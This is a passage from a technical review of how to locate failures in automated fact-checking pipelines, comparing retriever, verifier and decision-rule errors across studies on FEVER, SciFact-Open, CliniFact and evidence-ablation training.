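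## Finding which part of the pipeline fails

A transfer gap measures how much performance drops when the claims change, but it doesn't show which part of the pipeline causes the drop. The right repair depends on which part fails. A better verifier won't help if the retriever misses the evidence, and more searching only adds work if the verifier misinterprets evidence it already has.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give an example from FEVER, a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Their retriever found the right sentence, and the verifier's written reasoning concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but its verdict field read "supported". A checking rule then found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information" (NEI), which was also wrong. An accuracy score would have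 counted this as an error without showing that retrieval had succeeded.

### Testing one part at a time

The verifier is a sensible place to start because developers can test it without a retriever. They give it the annotated evidence for each target claim and compare its performance with that of a verifier trained on target claims and given the same evidence. Any gap between the two is not due to retrieval.

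NEI claims complicate this test, since many datasets have no annotated evidence for them. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) notes that in some datasets, NEI means the evidence itself reports that the question is still open, so developers can supply that evidence. For datasets like SciFact, they should supply the closest abstracts that fail to settle the claim, because an empty field would give away the answer, as it did in Kumar's study.

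The next test scores the retriever alone. The usual measure is recall at k, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the top k results, and k should match the number of results the pipeline passes on. Pavlíček and colleagues also record whether the annotated evidence first goes missing from the document collection, the retriever's candidates, or the passages selected for the verifier. A better ranking model can't recover a document that the collection lacks. Of 99 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, only 39 had all of their annotator-cited pages in the web archive.

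Finally, developers hold the retrieved passages and the verifier's scores fixed and recompute the verdicts with different thresholds and combination rules. This takes almost no computing if the pipeline saved the score for every possible verdict, not just the winning one.

The losses these tests reveal may not add up to the total loss. If a claim has both a retrieval error and a verifier error, fixing only one leaves the verdict wrong, so each fix may look nearly useless when tried alone.

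Pavlíček and colleagues tried this approach on 293 general claims from FEVER, an adversarially written successor called FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The verifier was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model. They began with tiny collections that held only annotated evidence, so that almost any search would succeed. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but accuracy was only 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. Always answering "refuted" would score 66% on AVeriTeC. The pipeline wrongly returned NEI for 34 supported or refuted claims, even though the verifier had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. More elaborate search procedures made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

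With the full collections, including all of Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the drop was in those labelled NEI, likely because the tiny collections contained nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65 NEI claims. A search of all of Wikipedia nearly always returns something related, which the verifier can mistake for evidence. If so, the larger collection exposed a weakness in the verifier, even though the retriever would seem the more obvious cause.

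These results are exploratory, because the team had used the same 293 claims while developing the system. When they repeated the same 293 requests to the verifier, with settings meant to remove randomness, 20 verdicts changed, so they don't treat differences of up to four points between methods as evidence that one is better. Running the unchanged pipeline twice is a simple precaution before attributing a small drop to any part of it.

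### A change of topic

Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, tested the retriever and the verifier separately when the topic of the claims changed. They took general claims from fact-checking websites, sorted them by topic with an automatic classifier, and made two sets of 7,900 claims, one about politics and one about miscellaneous subjects. Each claim had two evidence documents and was labeled supported or refuted. The dense retriever converted claims and documents into vectors and ranked the documents by how well their vectors matched the claim's. The verifier was a RoBERTa model.

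They used 60% of each set for training and 40% for testing. To test the verifier alone, they assumed the retriever had returned every relevant document. They scored the retriever with NDCG@10, a measure of the top ten results that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. The retriever, the verifier and the whole pipeline all did worse when the training claims came from the other topic.

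This comparison involves fewer differences besides topic than most tests between datasets. Both sets of claims came from the same websites, their evidence came from the same search engine, and about 33% of the claims in each topic group were supported, so topic is the most likely cause of the drop. The labels are rough, though. Karisani and Ji counted a claim as supported only if its website had rated it "true", and treated every other rating in a list of 179 as refuted. The evidence in the verifier's test was also imperfect, because it was whatever the search engine had returned for the claim. These flaws make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they affect models trained on either topic, so the models can still be compared.

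In their later experiments, a verifier trained on one topic and tested on another had an average macro-F1 of 62.5 across six pairs of topics when it received all the relevant documents. An ordinary pipeline trained on the source topic averaged 59.5, so imperfect retrieval lowered the score by about 3 points. On claims from the website Snopes, with three possible verdicts, the scores were 45.1 and 38.7, a difference of about 6 points. In both cases, most of the gap to a perfect score remained even without retrieval errors.

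A better retriever may also do little to improve the verdicts. For one pair of topics, Karisani and Ji's adaptation methods raised the retriever's NDCG@10 from 71.4 to 79.7, but switching off the retriever's adaptation in the full pipeline lowered macro-F1 by only 0.3 points.

A simple check on a trained retriever is to compare it with BM25, a standard formula that needs no training and ranks documents by the words they share with the claim. On the six topic pairs, BM25 averaged an NDCG@10 of 71.1, while a dense retriever trained on the other topic in each pair averaged 68.5. On Snopes, the dense retriever scored higher, 65.7 to 59.8. A trained retriever that scores below BM25 on target claims has probably overfit to its source data.

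### The same claims and a hundred times more abstracts

Karisani and Ji used claims unrelated to science, but Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) studied scientific claims in *SCIFACT-OPEN* and changed the evidence instead of the topic. They kept 279 of the 300 claims in SciFact's test set and enlarged the collection from about 5,000 research abstracts to 500,000. The new abstracts were a random sample from biology and medicine, while the old collection had leaned towards highly cited papers in prominent journals.

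They then ran five systems built for SciFact. A system scored a hit when it found an abstract with evidence about a claim and correctly labelled it as supporting or refuting the claim. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score with the small collection, then the large one. MultiVerS-10 is a version of MultiVerS trained with fewer irrelevant abstracts.

| System | Irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
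|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 | 68.2 → 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 75.8 → 54.7 | 63.5 → 46.5 | 69.1 → 50.3 |
| MultiVerS-10 | 10 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 73.0 → 53.0 | 67.6 → 51.3 |
| ARSJoint | 12 | 72.2 → 46.1 | 70.3 → 37.6 | 71.2 → 41.4 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 | 72.5 → 52.4 |

With the small collection, all five F1 scores were within 5 points of each other. With the large one, MultiVerS kept its precision and lost 30 points of recall, while VerT5erini kept most of its recall and lost 39 points of precision.

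Most of the missing recall arose in the verifier, even though the retriever had a hundred times more abstracts to search. All five systems used the same retriever, which passed on 50 abstracts per claim. Those abstracts included 438 of the 460 claim–abstract pairs identified as evidence, or about 95%. MultiVerS correctly labelled only about 187 of these 438 pairs, so it missed more than half of the evidence that reached it. The 95% somewhat overstates the retriever's recall, because evidence that the retriever missed usually went unidentified. Its recall was 89% on the 209 pairs from the original SciFact, whose builders had found them through citations, but that is still a much smaller loss than the verifier's.

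VerT5erini had the opposite problem. Its precision and recall imply that it returned about 1,240 supporting or refuting verdicts, of which about 310 counted as correct. The other 930 or so are only about 7% of the irrelevant abstracts it processed, but with about 48 irrelevant abstracts per claim, that rate produces more than three false pieces of evidence for each claim. MultiVerS made this error on about 0.5% of the irrelevant abstracts.

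### How irrelevant training examples set the balance

Wadden and colleagues attribute the two patterns mainly to negative sampling, which adds irrelevant abstracts to the training data with the label NEI. A ratio of 20 means that there are 20 added abstracts for each one that supports or refutes a claim. Training on this data teaches a verifier what irrelevant abstracts look like and that most abstracts are irrelevant.

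The ratio of irrelevant to relevant pairs in training affects borderline cases through Bayes' rule. Suppose an abstract's text is 15 times as likely to occur in a relevant pair as in an irrelevant one. A well-calibrated verifier trained at a ratio of 10 would put the odds of relevance at 15 to 10, a probability of 60%, and accept the abstract. At a ratio of 20, the odds would be 15 to 20, or 43%, and the verifier would return NEI.

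The two versions of MultiVerS fit this account well, since they differ only in the ratio. With the small collection, moving from 10 to 20 raised precision by 10.8 points and lowered recall by only 1.8, so a developer would choose 20. With the large collection, the same change lowered recall by 12.3 points. Familiar abstracts probably gave signals clear enough to pass the threshold at either ratio, while many unfamiliar ones passed at 10 but not at 20. Results on the development set therefore didn't show how much the higher ratio could lower recall.

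Average precision summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, so it helps show whether the systems needed only new thresholds. MultiVerS scored 44.9 and MultiVerS-10 scored 43.4, a difference well within sampling error, so those two differ mostly in their thresholds. VerT5erini scored only 27.5. No threshold would have made it match the other two, because it ranked too many irrelevant abstracts above relevant ones. This may be because it was trained without added irrelevant abstracts, although it also differs from the others in size and design.

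The kind of irrelevant example matters as well as the number. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained verifiers on SciFact with different kinds of NEI evidence and tested them on 54 examples that annotators had confirmed were related to the claim but insufficient to settle it. A verifier trained with randomly chosen, unrelated evidence recognised only 22% of these as NEI and called 57% supported. A verifier trained with evidence that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it recognised 69%. The abstracts that a retriever passes on are nearly always related to the claim, so training on random abstracts doesn't prepare a verifier well for them. The difference is much too large to be chance, even with only 54 examples.

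### How many abstracts to pass on

A retrieval depth that suits a small collection can still be too shallow for a larger one. VeriSci retrieved three abstracts per claim because that number worked best on the small SciFact collection. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) scored retrieval alone on SciFact-Open. BM25 found 66% of the known evidence in its top 50 results but only 31% in its top three. monoT5-3B, a neural model that reorders search results, found 89% in its top 50 and 48% in its top three.

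Part of this shortfall is unavoidable when a system retrieves only three abstracts per claim. Half of the evidence in SciFact-Open belongs to 34 well-studied claims, such as "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors". Even a perfect ranking could find at most 102 of their roughly 230 evidence pairs, which limits recall over the whole dataset to about 72%. Retrieving a fixed number of abstracts suits neither these claims nor the many that have one relevant abstract or none.

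MultiVerS did especially badly on well-studied claims, finding 22.5% of the evidence for them compared with 58.4% for the rest. VerT5erini's recall was similar in both groups (65.2% and 69.1%). Two operators running the same system would therefore see different failures if one's users ask about popular subjects and the other's ask about obscure genes.

Deng and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a verifier's probabilities of support and refutation to monoT5-3B's relevance score. This raised recall in the top three from 48% to 53%. Combining the scores also makes it harder to tell which part of the pipeline failed, because a verifier that does badly on new claims will now damage retrieval too.

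### Pooled annotation and its bias

All the SciFact-Open scores depend on which abstracts people read. The 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts form about 140 million pairs, far too many to label, so Wadden and colleagues used pooling, a method from search engine evaluation. They took the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems, removed duplicates, and gave the remaining 732 pairs to expert annotators, who found evidence in 251. Unlabelled pairs counted as NEI.

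Pooling favours the systems that contribute to the pool. If one of them finds an obscure but relevant abstract, an annotator will probably read it and the system will get credit, but a later system that correctly identifies a different one will be marked wrong. Wadden and colleagues measured this by rescoring each system as if its own predictions had not entered the pool. VerT5erini fell from 36.4 to 30.5, ParagraphJoint from 50.3 to 42.3 and MultiVerS-10 from 51.3 to 43.7. MultiVerS hardly changed (52.4 to 51.6) because it had found little new evidence.

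ARSJoint, which appeared too late to contribute to the pool, scored 41.4. That is 9 points below ParagraphJoint, but the gap nearly disappears when ParagraphJoint is also scored without its own contributions to the pool. Anyone who tests a new verifier on SciFact-Open should compare it with these lower scores, or pay annotators to read its most confident predictions. The bias may be larger for current language models, since they could find evidence that all four systems from 2021 missed.

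The pool also affects VerT5erini's very low precision. People had labelled only about a thousand pairs in total, so at least a couple of hundred of its 1,240 verdicts counted as wrong without anyone reading them. Some were probably right, but they were its less confident predictions, so reading them would be unlikely to close the gap with the other systems.

### Evidence that only partly fits

The larger collection also added evidence that matches the claims less closely. For 206 pairs, annotators recorded whether the abstract was as specific as the claim, and in 91 (44%) it was not. The evidence was narrower than the claim in 53 pairs, broader in 18, and about something closely related in 20. For example, one claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, while the abstract reports only that they prolong survival in women with gynaecological cancers.

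The annotators labelled that pair as supported because their convention treats evidence for a special case as support for the general claim, but evidence against a special case as NEI. This makes sense for a claim that something happens in at least some cases. For a claim meant to hold in general, one would expect the reverse, since a single counterexample can refute it but a single favourable case can't establish it. A careful verifier could therefore lose points for rejecting an inference that many scientists would also reject. Developers should read a sample of these errors before retraining anything, because some come from the labelling rule rather than the verifier.

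Mismatches of this kind also explain many conflicts between abstracts. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had one that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Most claims in the original SciFact have only one relevant abstract, so developers have few disagreements on which to test a rule for combining verdicts. A rule that looked harmless on SciFact may determine the answer for a fifth of the claims with several relevant abstracts in a larger collection.

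### A threshold chosen without NEI claims

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues built a combined SciFact and CliniFact benchmark that shows how a decision rule can fail. They stored the five sentences their retriever chose for each claim and gave the same sentences to every verifier, so retrieval can't explain the differences between verifiers. One verifier was a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probabilities that each sentence supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The others were three large language models (LLMs) with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

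To combine the NLI model's five judgements, they weighted each sentence's probabilities by its relevance and added them up. With S as the total for support and C as the total for contradiction, the rule is:

support score = S / (S + C)

Only a score between 0.48 and 0.52 gives NEI. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues sensibly left the neutral probability out of the formula to keep four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one that clearly supports the claim. But without it, the rule treats weak and strong evidence alike as long as the ratio of S to C is the same.

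For one CliniFact claim whose correct verdict was NEI, the neutral probability made up 97% of the weighted total. The remaining 3% split into about 1.65% for support and 1.35% for contradiction, which gives a score of 1.65 / 3.00, or about 0.55 (the exact score was 0.551). The pipeline returned "supported" because support exceeded contradiction by 0.3 percentage points, even though the neutral probability was far larger than either.

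The team had chosen both the formula and the threshold using 166 SciFact claims, none of them labeled NEI. Every NEI verdict on these claims was therefore an error, so tuning favored a rule that almost never returns one. The team had also tried a rule that uses the highest support and contradiction probabilities among the five sentences. That rule can return NEI when all five sentences are neutral, but it scored 64.5 on the tuning claims, against 72.4 for the formula they kept. The team had filtered out 110 claims without annotated evidence from SciFact's development set, which could have tested whether a rule returns NEI when it should.

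The NLI model's accuracy was 74.3% on SciFact and 27.0% on CliniFact. Splitting the results by verdict suggests that the gap has a cause other than an inability to handle clinical claims. The counts below follow from the published accuracies and recalls.

| Correct verdict | SciFact claims judged correctly | CliniFact claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 198 of 296 (67%) | 382 of 562 (68%) |
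| Refuted | 135 of 152 (89%) | no such claims |
| NEI | no such claims | 47 of 1,025 (5%) |

"Supported" is the only verdict that both datasets contain, and the model did equally well on it in both. The whole drop comes from the different mix of verdicts and the near-total failure on NEI claims. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues describe this failure as specific to CliniFact, but they can't establish that, because their benchmark has no NEI claims from SciFact. The same rule would probably have failed on SciFact's NEI claims too.

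### What the benchmark can attribute to the rule

A program given only the name of the dataset each claim came from would beat the NLI model on both accuracy and macro-F1. Answering "supported" for SciFact and NEI for CliniFact would be right for 64.9% of the claims, compared with 37.4% for the NLI model, and would give a macro-F1 of about 41. The best LLM, Qwen3 8B, reached a macro-F1 of 79.4, far more than the dataset's name could explain. On SciFact alone, however, the LLMs' accuracies of 70% to 78% are not much better than the 66% from always answering "supported".

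The study shows that the decision rule caused many of the errors. The pipeline got 978 NEI claims wrong, and in 61.5% of them (about 600), more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. The NLI model's output was correct in those cases, but the formula discarded it. In the other 380 or so, the model may have misclassified a related sentence as evidence, but the published results don't show which part failed.

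They also can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the formula. A higher threshold would have returned NEI more often, but Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did not test one on the full benchmark. It would not have fixed every case, since a claim with 2.9% for support and 0.1% for contradiction gets a support score of 0.97 and passes even their highest candidate threshold, 0.90. Using the neutral probability seems more promising, but a rule that returned NEI whenever it was above 90% would reject a supported claim in the benchmark whose neutral probability was 96%.

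The stored probabilities would allow a much better test. The team could restore SciFact's NEI claims, tune several rules on a development set that contains all three verdicts, and report recall for each verdict in each dataset. The models would need to run again only on the restored claims.

### Why requiring agreement lowered the scores

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also combined the NLI model with each LLM, hoping that requiring agreement would prevent mistakes. The pipeline returned a verdict if both models gave it, and NEI if they disagreed. However, macro-F1 fell from 79.4 to 73.9 for Qwen3, from 72.0 to 67.3 for Llama 3.1 and from 63.9 to 59.9 for Mistral.

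The rule changes an LLM's verdict to NEI only when the LLM has returned "supported" or "refuted" and the NLI model disagrees. This helps only if the correct verdict is NEI. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 correct ones. The net loss of 122 claims out of 2,035 accounts for the whole 6-point fall in accuracy. Qwen3 was already cautious, so the rule could correct few of its errors. Its precision on supported claims stayed at 94%, while its recall dropped from 63% to 49%.

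The benchmark's design made the loss look worse. It included no NEI claims from SciFact, so changing a SciFact verdict to NEI was always wrong, and accuracy there fell by 17 to 19 points. On CliniFact, where about 65% of the claims are NEI, the rule still lowered accuracy, but by only 1 to 3 points.

Pavlíček and colleagues had a similar problem with rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts. One rule required at least one passage that the verifier had marked as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict failed any rule, the pipeline replaced it with NEI. The pipeline gave 33 wrong NEI verdicts despite having complete evidence. These replacements produced 18 of them, and the verifier's own output was NEI for the other 15. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

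Both pipelines used NEI for uncertain judgements, although NEI is a verdict about the evidence. Allowing them to abstain would separate uncertainty from a lack of evidence. Qwen3 and the NLI model agreed on 31% of the claims, and their shared verdict was correct for 91% of those, compared with 81% for Qwen3 on all claims. An operator could therefore use agreement to help decide which verdicts to accept and which claims to pass to a person, rather than recording every disagreement as NEI.

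## Checking whether a good score rests on shortcuts or memory

A verifier can score well on a new dataset and still fail on users' claims, because it may reach the right verdict without using the evidence. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the verdict in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the evidence supports the claim. Kumar's empty evidence fields and the dataset names in the benchmark that merged SciFact with CliniFact were both shortcuts. A claim's wording can also be a shortcut. If annotators made refuted claims by adding "not" to supported ones, a verifier can learn that "not" means refuted. When two datasets are built this way, a verifier tuned on one can score well on the other and then do worse on claims that weren't written by negating others.

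A verifier may also answer from memory. A language model trained on text about drug A can label a claim about the drug as supported regardless of which abstract it is given. For well-known findings, memory and the abstract usually agree. They differ when a claim concerns a new trial, or when newer evidence has overturned the old finding.

Developers can look for both problems by changing what the verifier sees and checking whether its verdicts change as they should.

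### Hiding the evidence

Developers check for cues in the wording by training and testing a model of the same kind as the verifier on the claims alone, without the evidence. They compare its score with the score from giving every claim the same verdict. If the model scores clearly higher, something in the claims predicts the verdict.

SciFact's claims do contain shortcuts of this kind. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) reports that a model trained on SciFact's claims alone scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most common verdict. The experiment first appeared in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (March 2022), which cautions in a footnote that the score may not come from wording alone, since a pretrained model has probably read about some of the findings.

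Wright repeated the test with claims written by a program. To produce refuted claims, the program swapped a term for a related one from a medical vocabulary, for example turning "prevents" into "accelerates". A model trained on these claims alone scored close to chance on SciFact, and Wright concludes that the bias in SciFact's training claims is absent from the generated ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because the generated claims could have cues of their own that don't work on SciFact. Only a test on further generated claims would reveal them. Many of the labels were also doubtful. Annotators compared 100 of the program's negations with the original claims and judged only 15 definitely false and 75 possibly true. Wright made NEI examples by pairing the same sort of claim with a different abstract, so the wording could hardly separate NEI from the other verdicts.

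A high claim-only score suggests that the dataset contains cues, but the full verifier may not use them. To check, developers can split the test claims into those the claim-only model gets right and those it gets wrong, then score the full verifier on each group. A verifier that gets 95% of the first group right and 50% of the second is probably using the same cues. A small difference is weak evidence, because the second group may also contain harder claims. Developers can also test the source dataset's claim-only model on the target dataset. If it beats the constant answer there, the cues have carried over, and a small transfer gap is weaker evidence that the full verifier generalizes.

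Developers who prompt a language model without training it can leave out the evidence and ask for a verdict. The score then measures mostly what the model remembers. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 718 claims from five expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The correct verdict was always "supported" or "refuted", but models could also abstain.

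On the 406 claims from two of the biology databases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts about 55% of the time without any evidence. It abstained on a quarter of the claims, so it was right on about 74% of those it answered. With one abstract chosen by experts, its agreement rose to only 60.3%, and with five abstracts from a simple search it was 52.2%. The 60.3% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model reads abstracts, because the model scores about 55% from memory. The system that Ai and colleagues built, which searches repeatedly and records what it finds, reached about 78% on the same claims, a much better sign that evidence is affecting the verdicts.

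### Removing the evidence the verifier cites

A no-evidence test shows what a model could do from memory, but not what it does when it has evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers give the verifier a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and it returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. They then delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds.

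One sentence settles the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. With that sentence removed, the verifier should return NEI. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instead kept its verdict and cited another sentence that did not support it.

Deng and colleagues use only claims whose correct verdict is supported or refuted, and they keep scoring answers against that original verdict after the evidence has gone. A verifier that behaves well therefore drops to an accuracy of zero. With a₀ as the accuracy before any removal and a₁ as the accuracy after the first, they define:

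Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

They report it on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 means that no correct verdicts remain correct after the first removal. A similar measure, 1 − a₄ / a₀, covers all four rounds. A verifier could also lose accuracy by switching from supported to refuted, which would be no better than guessing, but such switches were rare, with a highest average rate of 2.98%.

One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER and tested it on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID, a set of COVID-19 claims with scientific evidence. The fine-tuned model got 90.04% of the SciFact claims right. Removing the sentences it had cited changed only 9.77% of those correct verdicts, a measure called sensitivity. The model therefore gave the same correct verdict without the cited sentences for about 81% of all the SciFact claims (90.04 × (1 − 0.0977)).

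### What a low sensitivity can mean

Deng and colleagues largely conclude that the model answers from memory, but valid evidence may remain after the first removal, in which case keeping the verdict is correct. On SciFact, the fine-tuned model cited only 43% of the annotated evidence sentences, so more than half were still there on the second attempt. Another version, trained on FEVER with more complete evidence labels, cited 75%. Its sensitivity was only a little higher, at 14.35, so leftover evidence probably explains a small part of the result.

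A larger problem is that standard fine-tuning seems not to have taught the model to answer NEI. Deng and colleagues excluded NEI claims from their datasets, and standard fine-tuning used only claims with their evidence intact. A model fine-tuned only on supported and refuted claims will tend to choose one of those verdicts even when it has no evidence for either. In SciFact's training set, about two-thirds of the claims labeled supported or refuted are supported. A model that answered "supported" whenever the evidence was removed would therefore keep an accuracy of about 66%, for a sensitivity of about 27, without using any memory of the claims.

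The fine-tuned model's 81% is well above that, so it was using more than a default answer. The extra accuracy could have come from memory, leftover evidence or the wording cues that Wright found. The gap is smaller on Climate-FEVER, where the model was still right on 78% of the claims after four removals, and always answering "supported" would be right on about 73%.

The later rounds help to separate leftover evidence from memory, because only the evidence runs out. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 83% to 31% after one removal and to about 1% after four. If it had been answering from memory, it should have kept more of its verdicts. It was more likely finding other sentences that were useful, or that it took to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning fell to about 6% on SciFact but only to about 27% on FEVER, whose claims concern well-known people and places,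 so reliance on memory is more plausible there. The paper's general conclusion, that untuned models rely more on memory than on the evidence, does not fit the SciFact results well.

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in the model's internal state. As they removed evidence from the prompt, they compared this state with the one produced by only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. The untuned model's state moved towards this memory-only state, though on SciFact the similarity rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. Some increase is to be expected even if the model recalls nothing, because removing evidence sentences makes the prompt more like one that has none.

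Developers who run this test can avoid some of these problems by using a verifier that has learned to return NEI, deleting the annotated evidence along with the cited sentences, and reading a sample of the cases where the verdict does not change. If the remaining text still supports the claim, the unchanged verdict is not an error.

### Training on inputs without the evidence

To make verdicts depend on evidence, Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). It uses each training claim twice. With all the sentences present, the model learns to return the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence sentences deleted, it learns to return NEI and cite nothing. The training loss adds the two parts:

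loss = − log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(NEI, no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

Annotators often mark enough evidence to settle a claim without marking all of it. The shortened text could then still support the claim, and the model would learn to ignore good evidence. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues had three language models search each text for more evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose.

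The table shows accuracy followed by Immediate Sensitivity, all for Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns are versions trained on FEVER.

| Test dataset | No fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Standard, with added evidence labels | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.08 / 43.79 | 96.18 / 10.75 | 96.06 / 10.80 | 95.66 / 99.06 |
| SciFact | 82.66 / 47.72 | 90.04 / 9.77 | 91.07 / 14.35 | 89.39 / 92.19 |
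| Climate-FEVER | 69.35 / 37.14 | 84.45 / 3.92 | 84.79 / 7.68 | 74.86 / 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 83.05 / 44.72 | 87.91 / 9.24 | 91.08 / 13.10 | 88.90 / 92.64 |

On SciFact the change is very large, with almost no loss of accuracy. A model with 90.04% accuracy keeps about 90% of its correct verdicts when the sentences it cited are removed, while one with 89.39% accuracy keeps about 8%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference.

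On Climate-FEVER, REAL lowers accuracy by 9.6 points compared with standard fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues mainly compare REAL with untuned models, which hides this loss because REAL gains 5.5 points over them on this dataset. The loss comes from training on inputs without evidence, not from the added evidence labels, since the standard model that used those labels scored 84.79%. Most likely, the model learned to return NEI more readily and did so for some claims whose evidence was present but scattered across separate sentences.

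REAL does better than standard fine-tuning on a stricter measure, which credits a verdict only if the model also cites at least one annotated evidence sentence. On Climate-FEVER, REAL scores 68.69 by this measure and standard fine-tuning scores 61.85. But standard fine-tuning with the added labels scores 74.86, so the better citations come from the labels, not from the training on missing evidence.

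REAL's lower accuracy is hard to interpret because the test excludes NEI claims. Every NEI verdict counts as an error in the accuracy column, so REAL's caution can only lower its score there. With real NEI claims in the test, it might have come out ahead. The experiment also doesn't compare REAL with standard fine-tuning on ordinary NEI examples. Qiu and colleagues had already found that training on related but insufficient evidence helps a verifier recognise it, and REAL may work mainly because it supplies such examples.

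High sensitivity is also weaker evidence after this training, because REAL trains the model on almost the same change that the test makes. It shows that the model notices when the relevant sentence is missing, but a model could learn to do that by looking for a sentence that resembles the claim, without checking whether the two agree.

### Changing the correct verdict

Developers can test whether a verifier uses the findings in the evidence by editing a claim or its evidence so that the correct verdict changes, then counting how often the verifier gets both versions right. They might change "lowered blood pressure" to "raised blood pressure" in an abstract, or alter a number in a table. A second person should check the new verdict by judging the edited version without being told the intended answer.

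Editing the evidence, as SciClaimEval does, is the stronger test. A verifier that relies only on the claim's wording or on memory gives the same answer before and after the edit, so its pair accuracy is zero. The edit must not leave signs of editing, such as a column that no longer adds up to its total.

Editing the claim is easier, but wording and memory can then still help the verifier. The usual edits also change the most prominent part of the claim, so a verifier can pass by checking only that part. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built claims to expose this shortcut. Suppose a trial report finds that a drug lowered blood pressure overall, but not in people over 60. The report supports the prominent part of the claim "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults of all ages", but contradicts the qualification "of all ages". Liu and colleagues call such claims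 compositionally infeasible, because catching the error usually means combining several pieces of the evidence.

The researchers started with supported claims from three datasets, which use clinical trial reports (NLI4CT), scientific tables (SciTab) and charts (SciVer). For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts found directly in the evidence, three relationships between those facts, and three conclusions drawn from those relationships. It then introduced an error into one relationship or conclusion, for instance by extending a finding to the wrong group, and wrote a new claim based on that error, leaving the five facts unchanged. After a human check, 203 clinical claims, 200 table claims and 180 chart claims remained.

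They tested eight commercial models, which had to accept or reject each claim. Rejection was correct both for contradicted claims and for claims without enough support, so the test doesn't separate refuted from NEI. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of false claims rejected, first for those in the original datasets and then for the new false claims. The second column is the percentage of true claims accepted, averaged here over the three datasets.

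| Model | True claims accepted | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 83.0 | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 82.9 | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
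| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0 | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.8 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

All 24 rejection rates fell, by between 2 and almost 27 points. The smallest falls could easily be noise, because with about 200 claims in each group, a difference between two rates near 90% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. The labels are also uncertain, because one of the paper's authors checked all the new claims alone while looking at the error GPT-5-mini was supposed to introduce, and someone who knows where an error should be is more likely to find it. If 5% of the new claims were acceptable, even a perfect verifier's rejection rate would fall by 5 points. Label errors are unlikely to explain falls of 15 points or more, since GPT-5.4 had much less trouble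 with the same claims.

Liu and colleagues found little support for two simpler explanations. The new claims are longer than the old ones, but lengthening 50 of the ordinary false claims in each dataset made little difference. When a Gemini model reworded the new claims, GPT-5-mini did not do consistently better or worse, so the GPT models probably did not benefit from familiarity with the generator's style.

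The second column may explain why some models did better than others. The two models that accepted the most true claims, o4-mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had the largest falls on average. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models had the smallest, but they rejected nearly half of the true claims about charts. A verifier that rejects more claims, true or false, will look robust on a test of only false claims, so any contrast test should include true claims of similar length and complexity.

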